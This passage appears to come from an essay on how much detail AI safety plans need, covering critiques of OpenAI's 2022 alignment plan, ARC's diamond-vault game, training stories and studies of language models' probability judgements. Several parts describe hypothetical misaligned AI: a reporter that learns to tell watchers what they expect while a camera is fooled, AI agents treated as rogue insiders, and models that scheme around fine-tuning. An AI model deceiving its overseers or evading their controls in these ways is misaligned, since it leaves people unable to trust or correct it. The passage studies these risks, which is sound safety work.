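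The best reply to a defence in general terms is that it can hide the hardest part of the problem. OpenAI's plan needs an AI system that is useful for alignment research before it is dangerous. OpenAI's list of the plan's limitations included the possibility that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous. OpenAI didn't explain how it would find out whether they were, or what it would do if so. Someone who heard only that OpenAI would build an AI to help solve alignment might never think of this problem.

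OpenAI gave specific results to defend the other two parts. People preferred InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, to a model 100 times larger without that training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In a summarising task, people found 50% more flaws in a model's work when they had model-written critiques.

These results were for 2022 models, while the plan depends on much more capable ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and didn't expect human feedback to be enough to align artificial general intelligence. It had no results for the third part of the plan, because no model was capable enough yet. The plan was therefore most detailed on the parts least in doubt. If people average the plausibility of a story's claims, as Yudkowsky argues, the solid results could have made the untested part look stronger. OpenAI may not have intended this,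 since it could only report the experiments it had done.

### "Not S.M.A.R.T."

Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but strongly supported its decision to publish a plan. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. They also invited readers to comment on OpenAI's plan.

Søren Elverlin responded by checking the plan against S.M.A.R.T., a management checklist that requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Elverlin argued that the plan met none of these criteria. Its goals amounted to AI that is "value aligned" and follows "human intent", neither of which anybody had a good way to measure. An AI able to do alignment research probably wouldn't be narrow enough to be safe. Success wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, and the plan had no dates or criteria for moving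 from one part to the next. Elverlin also wanted to know how OpenAI would divide its resources between alignment and making AI more capable.

Elverlin thought most of these faults would be hard or impossible to fix, so expected the plan to fail. But several of the complaints are about how well outsiders could follow the plan's progress. A missing deadline makes it harder to notice that a method isn't working, but doesn't make the method itself worse.

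Elverlin suggested more tentatively that the work might be "alignment-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A commenter replied that the same evidence would fit a company that was trying hard and had shared an unfinished plan. The commenter asked Elverlin to either make it clearer that the accusation was speculative or acknowledge having other reasons for it, and Elverlin agreed to do both. The plan had no dates, but readers can't determine the reason from its text.

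Leike welcomed the criticism. In the comments on *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, OpenAI's side linked to a longer defence of the plan, partly to give critics "additional surface area". In this case, a proponent added detail while expecting it to attract more objections.

In July 2023, OpenAI added a deadline and a computing budget to the plan. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, which would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed this as a real commitment, but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan because it didn't seem to make the hard parts any easier. The deadline and budget could answer some of Elverlin's objections, but not doubts about the method.

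OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. The effort was planned to take four years but lasted less than one, so its end is poor evidence about whether the method would have worked.

### Attacking one step

Another critic in the same discussion answered each part of OpenAI's plan with an existing essay. The three essays covered cases where trial and error fails, the difficulty of dividing problems into smaller ones, and "Godzilla strategies", which use AI to help align AI. The critic said the essays covered the plan's most serious problems, but not all of them.

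An objection to one step does more damage when the plan has no backup. The parts of OpenAI's plan form a chain, since the first two mostly prepare for the third. Suppose a reader gives them an 80%, 70% and 60% chance of working, each assuming the earlier ones worked. The plan's overall chance is then 34%. If a critic persuades the reader to halve the last figure, the overall chance also halves, to 17%. If OpenAI had an independent backup with a 50% chance of working, the same objection would lower the overall chance of success only from 67% to 58%.

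*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* focuses on the third part, and on the worry that AI research assistants would speed up work on more capable AI more than work on alignment. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* similarly argues that alignment is harder to automate. One reader praised it for criticising the plan at "the right level of detail".

A defender could reply that companies will automate work on more capable AI anyway, so refusing to automate alignment research would only leave it further behind. The concern is less hypothetical now that METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, though METR's assessment doesn't show whether alignment research or work on more capable AI is speeding up more.

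### When the objection is to the whole approach

Extra detail about a plan's steps won't reassure a critic who thinks the plan solves the wrong problem. In 2022, Soares reviewed more than ten approaches to alignment and argued that most missed the central difficulty. Soares expected AI to take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on but its alignment does not. Soares compared this to how evolution shaped humans to have children, but humans became clever enough to invent birth control.

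Soares agreed that it would be good to train AI to be truthful, but asked what would keep it truthful after the sharp left turn. He didn't require a plan to be likely to work. He gave John Wentworth credit for attacking the central problem with research on concepts that people and AI systems might share, even though he expected the research to fail.

Several of the researchers replied:

- Rohin Shah agreed that the plans Shah considered didn't do much about a sharp left turn, mainly because Shah thought one was unlikely.
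- Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%, and thought Soares was too confident in it.
- The main author of a paper's appendix on truthful AI and alignment said that training AI to be truthful was never meant as a plan for the central problems.
- Stuart Armstrong said that Soares had picked out a minor part of the work, having AI systems ask people about ambiguous cases, which Armstrong had repeatedly tried to play down.

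Armstrong complains about what Soares's summary left out. Soares had reduced a research programme to two sentences, one of them about the minor part. But Soares had warned readers that the post might misrepresent people, and had quoted Armstrong at length before summarising.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), responded that Soares's own argument was vague. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might be thinking after a sharp left turn and why a particular method would fail on it. Without that detail, Christiano couldn't tell whether the problem was real. But he granted that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC, whose hopes for a solution were also vague.

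Wentworth objected that working out how to state a problem concretely can be the hardest part of solving it. Researchers who work only on problems they can already state clearly might then never reach the one that matters. Christiano answered that a problem could be stated concretely without being formalized, by giving examples of the difficulty and pointing to where it would break a particular approach.

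Another commenter noticed that Christiano was asking for concrete problems, while Soares and Yudkowsky were asking for concrete solutions. Christiano thought their own side was vague about both. Christiano expected Soares and Yudkowsky to say that ARC was concrete about parts that don't matter and pushed all the difficulty into the parts it was still vague about. A critic could say the same of OpenAI's plan, which gives numbers for the first two parts but not the third.

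### The builder and the breaker

ARC responded to such disputes with a game whose rules set who has to add detail, and when. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose video looks best. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake would look fine on video. The AI's predictions depend on information about the swap, so the researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions about what is actually happening.

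A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a case in which it fails. The first round goes like this:

| Player | Move |
|---|---|
| Builder | Train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the right answer, and hope it is also honest about complicated ones |
| Breaker | Suppose the AI and the people each reason with their own Bayesian network, and the AI's network includes things people don't know about |
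| Builder | The reporter should translate what the AI knows into terms people understand |
| Breaker | It could instead learn to predict what a person watching the video would say |
| Builder | Argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would produce the honest reporter after all, or else propose a new method |

The breaker wins this round because the training data doesn't favour an honest reporter over one that imitates people. People know the right answer to every training question, so both reporters would give exactly the same answers. If the AI later fools the camera in a way no person would notice, the imitator will report that the diamond is safe.

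The builder then has to add something, so in the next round a person operates the vault, tries to trick the other people watching, and supplies the correct answers. A reporter that imitates the watchers would now get some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would see through the person's tricks but could still miss one based on physics that people don't understand.

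Both players can start with loose ideas. If the breaker can't find a case that defeats a whole family of methods, the builder fills in more details to make the breaker's job easier. Either player should be able to be more precise if asked, just as a mathematician should be able to write out an informal proof in full. The breaker has to specify only details that matter, and can leave out irrelevant ones such as who is president. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for new ideas, but required them to handle the counterexamples ARC had already published or explain why those cases were impossible.

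A method loses the game if it fails in any possible case, however unlikely, because ARC wanted methods that would work even in the worst case. The game isn't designed to estimate risk. ARC considered even the first method plausible, though someone who sees the breaker win repeatedly could easily conclude that these methods would probably fail in practice.

### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed that anyone training an AI system should write a "training story" explaining what kind of model they expect to get and why. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system*, a summary of Hubinger's proposal, divides a story into four parts. The parts appear below for an AI that recognises cats, and for OpenAI's research assistant as *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* reconstructs them.

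| Question | Cat recogniser | OpenAI's research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How will the trained model work? | It recognises cats by the visual cues people use | It is a language model that does alignment research, by some unstated process |
| Why would any model like that be safe? | Those cues don't give it goals of its own | It does only alignment research and has no goals of its own |
| What must be true of any model this training produces? | It labels the training pictures correctly | It does well by a standard that AI systems help people apply |
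| Why would training produce this model and not another that also does well? | Using human cues may be the simplest way to label the pictures | Its task is narrow, and weaker assistants help develop and test it |

Researchers found that image classifiers use different cues from people, so the cat story turned out to be partly wrong. The story was specific enough for evidence to contradict it, unlike a vaguer claim such as "the model learns to recognise cats".

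Hubinger usually wants the trained model described in as much detail as possible. The description should be easy to divide into pieces that researchers can check, and should make it easier to argue that the model would be safe and that training would produce it. Hubinger also wants to know how bad the outcome would be if part of this account were slightly wrong.

By this standard, the biggest problem with OpenAI's plan was that it described what the assistant would do but not how it would work. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* concedes that this may be harsh, since OpenAI wanted a research assistant precisely because people couldn't yet answer such questions. Weaker assistants that nobody fully understands might still be safe and help people understand stronger ones.

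Training stories don't suit a proposal that tries to show a model is safe without explaining how it works inside, so they aren't a neutral test of how detailed a plan is. A critic who asks for a training story has already decided which kind of detail matters most.

### Requests and plans since 2025

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that there were too few detailed public plans. Hobbhahn thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and found existing lists of safety measures insufficient for such high stakes.

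A request for detail also affects what the plan covers. One commenter on Marius Hobbhahn's post liked it but pointed out that it assumed governments wouldn't react in time. A plan written on that assumption could describe every step a company should take and still leave out work that might get a government involved or help it act well.

Three months later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the Google plan that Dickens examined. It assumes that AI capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps. Shah had disagreed with Soares about almost the same thing in 2022. Because the plan states this assumption, critics no longer have to guess whether the plan depends on it, although stating it doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

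*Google DeepMind: An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes specific techniques, such as having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. One commenter, who hadn't read most of the paper, liked its content and was glad that the company could put it into practice quickly. But the commenter thought safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on good plans than on whether leaders would agree to measures that required sacrifices. If so, adding more technical detail to the plan would do little to reduce the risk.

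Publishing more can also reveal choices that critics dislike. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* praises OpenAI's recent openness as "extremely helpful and refreshing". One reader took OpenAI's statement to mean that it might keep using a model internally, under tight restrictions, after learning that the model was misaligned. The reader hadn't seen anyone else point this out.

Google DeepMind's newest plan starts from the possibility that alignment fails, and it offers the kind of backup that Dickens wants. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a 35-page report that treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders and calls for layers of security around them.

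### Does each side ask as much of itself?

Critics don't always give the level of detail they demand. Elverlin criticised OpenAI for leaving its main terms undefined, but also made the vague claim that much easier problems than alignment research are "AGI-complete", meaning roughly that they need fully general intelligence. When a reader asked what this meant, Elverlin said they hadn't seen a rigorous treatment of the idea, but made the claim more precise by arguing that writing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* should take at least as much general intelligence as driving from New York to San Francisco. Elverlin also offered to bet that if AI could write the book first, it would be able to make the drive within three months.

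Elverlin also wrote that the launch of ChatGPT seemed not to have gone as OpenAI expected, but admitted when questioned that the evidence for this was weak. OpenAI had promised to be transparent about how well its alignment techniques worked, but Elverlin couldn't tell from the outside whether the plan was on track.

There is also evidence of even-handedness. Elverlin said that nobody else had a realistic plan for solving alignment either. Soares admitted to working on the problem for a few years and failing, and disclosed that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost every researcher whose new work, in Soares's view, seemed to address the central problem. We would expect this from an organisation that funds the work it believes in, though some readers will see favouritism in it.

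These are a few exchanges between unusually outspoken people, and nobody has measured whether critics or proponents generally apply a double standard. Demanding more detail from one side can also be fair. Shah wrote that Soares's confidence would matter more if Soares were pushing for a decision that required others to defer to it. By the same reasoning, a company that asks the public to accept a dangerous technology should give more detail than someone who only doubts its plan, and a critic who wants to stop the company should give more than one who only has questions.

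### When is it fair to leave out the details?

Leaving out details is justified when nobody could know them yet, but looks evasive when the writer could have supplied them. Most of what critics found missing from OpenAI's 2022 plan fits one of these cases, though the judgements below are inferences.

| Missing detail | Could OpenAI have supplied it in 2022? |
|---|---|
| A definition of human values precise enough to program | No, because nobody had one |
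| How the future research assistant would work inside | Probably not, because the assistant didn't exist |
| How much computing power alignment would get | Yes, since OpenAI announced a figure within a year |
| What results would justify moving to the next part | Yes, at least provisionally |
| What OpenAI would do if the first useful assistant was already dangerous | Yes, as a plan for that case |

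The last row is an example of the kind of plan Yudkowsky and Soares suggested to the other companies, with branches where the planners are uncertain. OpenAI couldn't have known whether the first useful assistant would be dangerous, but it could have said how it would test for this and what it would do in either case.

A writer who knowingly leaves something out isn't always being evasive. Writers have limited time, and *Our approach to alignment research* was a blog post. Google DeepMind (2025) called its much longer paper a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. Elverlin accepted that OpenAI had called its post an "approach" and not a plan for surviving AI, but thought this just meant OpenAI had written about the wrong subject. A better test of evasiveness is how the writer responds when asked for more detail. ARC's rule, that either player must be able to add detail on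 request, would let a company publish a short plan without letting it avoid questions.

The reason a detail is missing from a plan should also affect the judged risk. If nobody could have provided it, the reader learns nothing new about the company and should base the risk estimate on how often plans at that stage work out. If the company could easily have provided it but refused when asked, the reader has some reason to suspect that the answer is bad and to raise the estimate.

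## Do AI models used as judges react to detail as people do?

AI models make some of the same mistakes as people when they judge an event and its parts separately, though recent models seem to make some of them less often. Nobody appears to have tested whether a longer description of the same safety plan changes the risk a model assigns to it.

Researchers now propose using language models to review safety arguments. Barrett and colleagues, for example, suggest using them to search for defeaters and estimate how likely each is to be right. A model can write forty defeaters almost as easily as four, so any effect of a list's length could matter more when models do the reviewing.

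### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

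Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The copies were better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. However, the copies' forecasts were also less extreme, and good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers had been "yes", someone who forecast 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated.

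The copies then estimated the probability of eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse safety case.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
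| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

Repeating the whole process ten times gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. This shows that the method is reproducible, but not that it is accurate, because 50 copies of one model share its errors. Seven of the eight estimates are also too close together to help a developer much in deciding which defeater to address first. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. This figure isn't a forecast for a finished safety case, because Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

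They note that a prompt could include some or all of the evidence for a claim. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides how much detail the copies see.

### Rain, cold and GPT-4

An early test found that models' probabilities for related events didn't fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. One of the rules they checked was

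P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Suppose it rains (A) on 40 days in 100 and is cold (B) but dry on another 20. Then it is rainy or cold on 60 days, and 40 + 20 − 60 = 0. If a model moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards 50%, it will give 42%, 26% and 58%. The two parts then total 68%, which is 10 points more than the model's 58% estimate for rain or cold.

All four models' answers broke such rules in the same pattern as people's answers. The larger model in each family was more consistent on average, but no model was perfectly consistent.

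Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave like a judge who starts with a vague expectation and adjusts it using a few examples, which pulls every estimate towards the middle. Costello and Watts's noise theory gives exactly the same three figures if the judge misreads 10% of memories, and the results couldn't distinguish between the two theories.

### Options that lose probability when merged

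The closest test of unpacking in current models involves questions about pictures. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied the d3 family of decision models, which return a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question instead of writing an answer. When they asked the smallest model where a guitar was in relation to a dog, it gave 98% to the correct option, "upper left". They then merged that option with "bottom right". The merged option could not be less probable than "upper left" alone, but the model gave it 31% and chose "center".

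Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest of the five models rated the merged option an average of 11.5 points below the summed ratings of its parts, and the largest rated it 5.4 points below. In 31% of cases, the smallest model rated the merged option at least five points below one of its parts.

Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 61% to 67% but left the average gap at 12.3 points, so a model can get better at answering questions without becoming more consistent. When Noh and colleagues instead trained it on the same questions with the options grouped in different ways, their main measure of inconsistency fell by more than half.

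The models gave a merged option a probability closer to the average of its parts than to their sum, which resembles the mistake of the people who averaged the flea percentages. If language models treat safety plans the same way, a plan that groups its dangers under "technical failures" could get a lower risk score than one that lists them separately. But the result comes from small models looking at photographs, so it is only weak evidence about how models would judge safety plans.

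### Are newer models better with combined events?

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that GPT-5 made far fewer conjunction errors than people. Shortly before the 2020 US election, people estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various combinations of states. GPT-5 later answered the same questions while playing 553 of these people, using their age, sex, education and home state. People rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%.

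GPT-5's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state also added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by about 25 points on average. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its figure for the first candidate was still visible when it gave one for the second.

Models do worse when they answer the two questions separately. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probabilities of success and failure in 60 scenarios, such as passing an exam. The two probabilities should total 100%. The table gives the averages for five models, leaving out answers of exactly 50%.

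| Model | Success plus failure |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 117% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 104% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% |

Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimistic and a total below it pessimistic. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers for success and failure would not change it. It can show that a model's answers are inconsistent, but not whether they lean optimistic or pessimistic. For a safety plan, a model with a total of 110% might put the chance of success at 60%, which implies a 40% risk of failure, but put that risk at 50% when asked about it directly. The medical students who judged a heart-attack patient had a total of 99%, so people may be more consistent than most of these models on this point.

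Conjunction errors were rarer. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, made them in 0% to 10% of 50 test items. But a good score on a well-known problem may only mean that the problem was in the model's training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a classic problem about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials, but was wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version.

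Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, avoided this difficulty by inventing new characters. One was Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. Models rated how likely it was that he drove a truck for a living, and how likely it was that he drove a truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Jhang compared asking about such statements one at a time with asking about them together. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking separately raised the rating of the combined statement by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to its less likely part. Even with separate questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the Gemini settings rated the combined statement as less likely than that part on average, as they should.

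### What extra text does to an estimate

One more sentence can change a model's estimate a lot. When Cho and Koshiyama added a favourable sentence to a scenario, such as one about a founder's ten years in the industry, estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. These changes could be reasonable, because experience is evidence about whether a start-up will succeed. But when the evidence got steadily stronger in one direction, the five models' estimates failed to follow it consistently in 27% to 47% of tests, depending on the model, which is harder to justify.

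Irrelevant text can also make a model's probabilities less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share price was to rise or fall by certain amounts the next day. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers, which ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

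Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding details irrelevant to the share price could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Adding a real news headline also increased it, while adding a summary of how often the price had recently moved by each amount reduced it. The effect therefore depended on the content of the extra text, not just its length.

The inconsistency could also make the whole look too likely. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two ranges of price changes, a total of 78.3%, but gave 81.7% to the two ranges together. A long safety plan full of background material could therefore make a model's risk estimate less reliable without pushing it in a predictable direction.

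Safety plans often describe risks in words, which models don't interpret quite as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert such words into percentages. On average, the models put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% in older studies of people. Most also gave higher figures than people did for "unlikely" and "improbable". A model that converts a company's "unlikely" into a number may therefore report a higher risk than a human reader would, and a longer plan contains more of these words.

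### Does it help to ask more than once?

Asking a model for several estimates in one answer doesn't reliably reduce bias. Jhang asked six model configurations for five estimates with a weight for each, then compared the weighted average with a single direct answer. Some errors shrank and others grew. The only effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance was an increase in error for gpt-oss-120b.

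Separate runs seem more useful. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its probabilities for related events often conflicted. For example, such a system might rate a candidate as more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. For sets of outcomes whose probabilities should total 100%, averaging ten runs reduced conflicts by 42%. A second model, trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one, reduced them by 86%.

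This is mildly encouraging for the model-based Delphi method, since averaging the answers of 50 copies should remove much of the random variation. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the copies share, such as giving a merged danger too little probability.

### Scoring one page and fifty pages

Suppose a company asks a model to score a one-page safety plan and a fifty-page version of the same plan. The difference between the scores will probably depend on whether the model gives each plan one overall score or scores its parts separately.

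Scoring each failure separately is the bigger worry, because a model's small errors add up just as people's do. If a model overestimated the probability of each of forty unlikely failures by one percentage point, the total would be 40 points too high.

When a model gives a single overall risk estimate, it is unclear whether more detail would raise or lower it. The list of failures might raise the estimate, as it often does with people. But a model might also treat length as a sign of careful work and lower it. Similarly, Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others, who found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. None of the experiments described here tested whether current models prefer longer documents.

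The direct test would be easy to run. A fifty-page plan usually contains new evidence, which should change the estimate, so researchers would also need a version that restates the one-page plan at length without adding anything. They would give each of the three versions to several models many times, using separate sessions so that no model could see its earlier answers. Half of the sessions would ask about success and half about failure. A consistent gap between the estimates for the one-page plan and its padded version would be an effect of length alone. The plan should also be new, because a familiar problem can reveal little, as Jev's 500 correct answers show.

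## Which level of detail gives the most accurate judgement?

Breaking a plan into parts makes a risk estimate more accurate if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and if their mistakes about the parts don't all push the estimate in the same direction. Otherwise, people can judge the risk more accurately from the short description.

Most of the experiments in earlier sections show that people give different estimates for short and long descriptions, but not which estimates are more accurate. There is evidence both that people overlook dangers that aren't listed and that they exaggerate dangers that are. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, the separate estimates for natural causes of death (73% in total) were closer to the truth than the single estimate (58%), because more than 90% of deaths in the United States are from natural causes. But the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates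 for the four outcomes of a heart attack totalled 164%, so some of them must have been too high. Itemised budgets were almost exactly right for a normal week's spending but too high for a single event.

### Packs of film and bushels of wheat

Questions with known answers can show which method works better. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 business school students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of those packs that were colour film. Combining these figures gave an answer.

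The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5. The table gives the median scores for the two groups that answered all five questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Group A, direct | Group A, in parts | Group B, direct | Group B, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
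| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent in for a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 | 351.0 | 184.7 |

Working in parts usually helped, most of all with the questions students knew least about. But the researchers had chosen parts that people were likely to know something about. When 11 other students divided two of the problems themselves, they did worse on both than 11 who received ready-made parts, though the difference could be due to chance.

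A later study, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), found that working in parts can also make estimates worse. MacGregor and Armstrong put ten questions to 280 people. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and working in parts improved the estimates for five of them. For the area of the United States in square miles, the average error fell from a factor of 34 to a factor of 1.7. The other four questions had answers of about 4,000 or less, and working in parts worsened the estimates for three of them. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, the error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

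Dividing one error factor by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold for large quantities, and errors about one and a half times as large for small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold because they subtract one factor from the other.

The question about Argentines went badly because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People disagreed as much about each part as about the final answer, and their median estimate of the US population was wrong by a factor of two. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends dividing a question only if the estimator can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

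People also overestimated their accuracy. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who worked through a question in parts expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

The risk of a safety plan is a probability, but none of these questions involved estimating one. A risk of 15% or 34% isn't extreme, so the results for small quantities may be the better guide. MacGregor and Armstrong expected direct estimates to be poor for tiny numbers such as one in 10 million, but didn't test this. If they are right, breaking an estimate into parts should help more with the chance that a particular model causes a catastrophe next week than with the chance that a monitoring plan works.

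There is even less evidence about multiplying the probabilities of steps. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review which found that few researchers had compared forecasts made in parts with forecasts made as a whole. Some of the successes involved separating a series of figures into its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation, which is quite different from multiplying the chances that several things all happen. According to the review, dividing a question can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making many estimates tires people out. Someone scoring a long AI safety plan step by step could have both problems.

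### When mistakes cancel and when they compound

In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two estimates that are both 20% too high multiply to a figure 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product would be only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

The same thing happens with the company's monitoring plan. Suppose each of its four steps really has a 90% chance of success, but a reader's estimate for each step is off by five percentage points.

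| The reader's four estimates | Calculated risk |
|---|---|
| All correct (90%) | 34% |
| Two too high (95%) and two too low (85%) | 35% |
| All too high (95%) | 19% |
| All too low (85%) | 48% |

If the errors in the four estimates are random and unrelated, and typically five points each, the calculated risk will typically be wrong by about seven points. The four steps are then more accurate for a reader whose direct estimates are typically wrong by ten points. But if one attitude, such as trust in the company, biases all four estimates in the same direction, the calculated risk will be wrong by about 15 points, and the direct estimate is better.

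Dividing the plan further helps only if the smaller steps are easier to judge. With eight steps at about 95% each and a typical error of still five points per step, the calculated risk would typically be wrong by about ten points. For eight steps to give a more accurate result than four steps, the typical error per step would have to fall below four points.

Errors cancel more easily when the parts are alternative situations instead of steps. The University of Illinois' *Don Kleinmuntz* describes his research on this kind of division, in which a person estimates a probability under several background conditions and combines the answers. Suppose a reader judges the plan's risk in four equally likely situations and is typically wrong by ten points in each. The average will typically be wrong by five points if the errors are unrelated, but by ten if they are all the same.

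*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), by Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, derives a formula for the random error in such a combined estimate and compares it with the error in a direct one. The formula can't correct a bias that affects every part, such as the multiple-stage fallacy.

### The pull towards equal shares

When people divide probability among categories, they tend to make the shares too equal. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same share and then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis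 showed it.

Wording alone may change a person's estimate, even when two questions mean the same thing. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 50%. If asked instead whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from 14%.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies of this effect with 603 Americans. They mostly found the effect again, but it was weaker. They didn't find consistent support for it in one of the original questions or in the study where people chose between two rewards instead of estimating a probability. The wording of a risk form may therefore change a regulator's estimate more reliably than their decision.

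A simple model illustrates the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judgement as a mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief. Suppose the evidence suggests a 10% risk that a safety plan fails, and a reviewer gives 80% weight to the evidence and 20% to a prior belief that each listed outcome is equally likely.

| Categories on the form | Share for failure if all are equal | Judged risk |
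|---|---|---|
| One for failure, one for success | 50% | 18% |
| Four for failure, one for success | 80% | 24% |
| One for failure, four for success | 20% | 12% |
| Four for failure, four for success | 50% | 18% |

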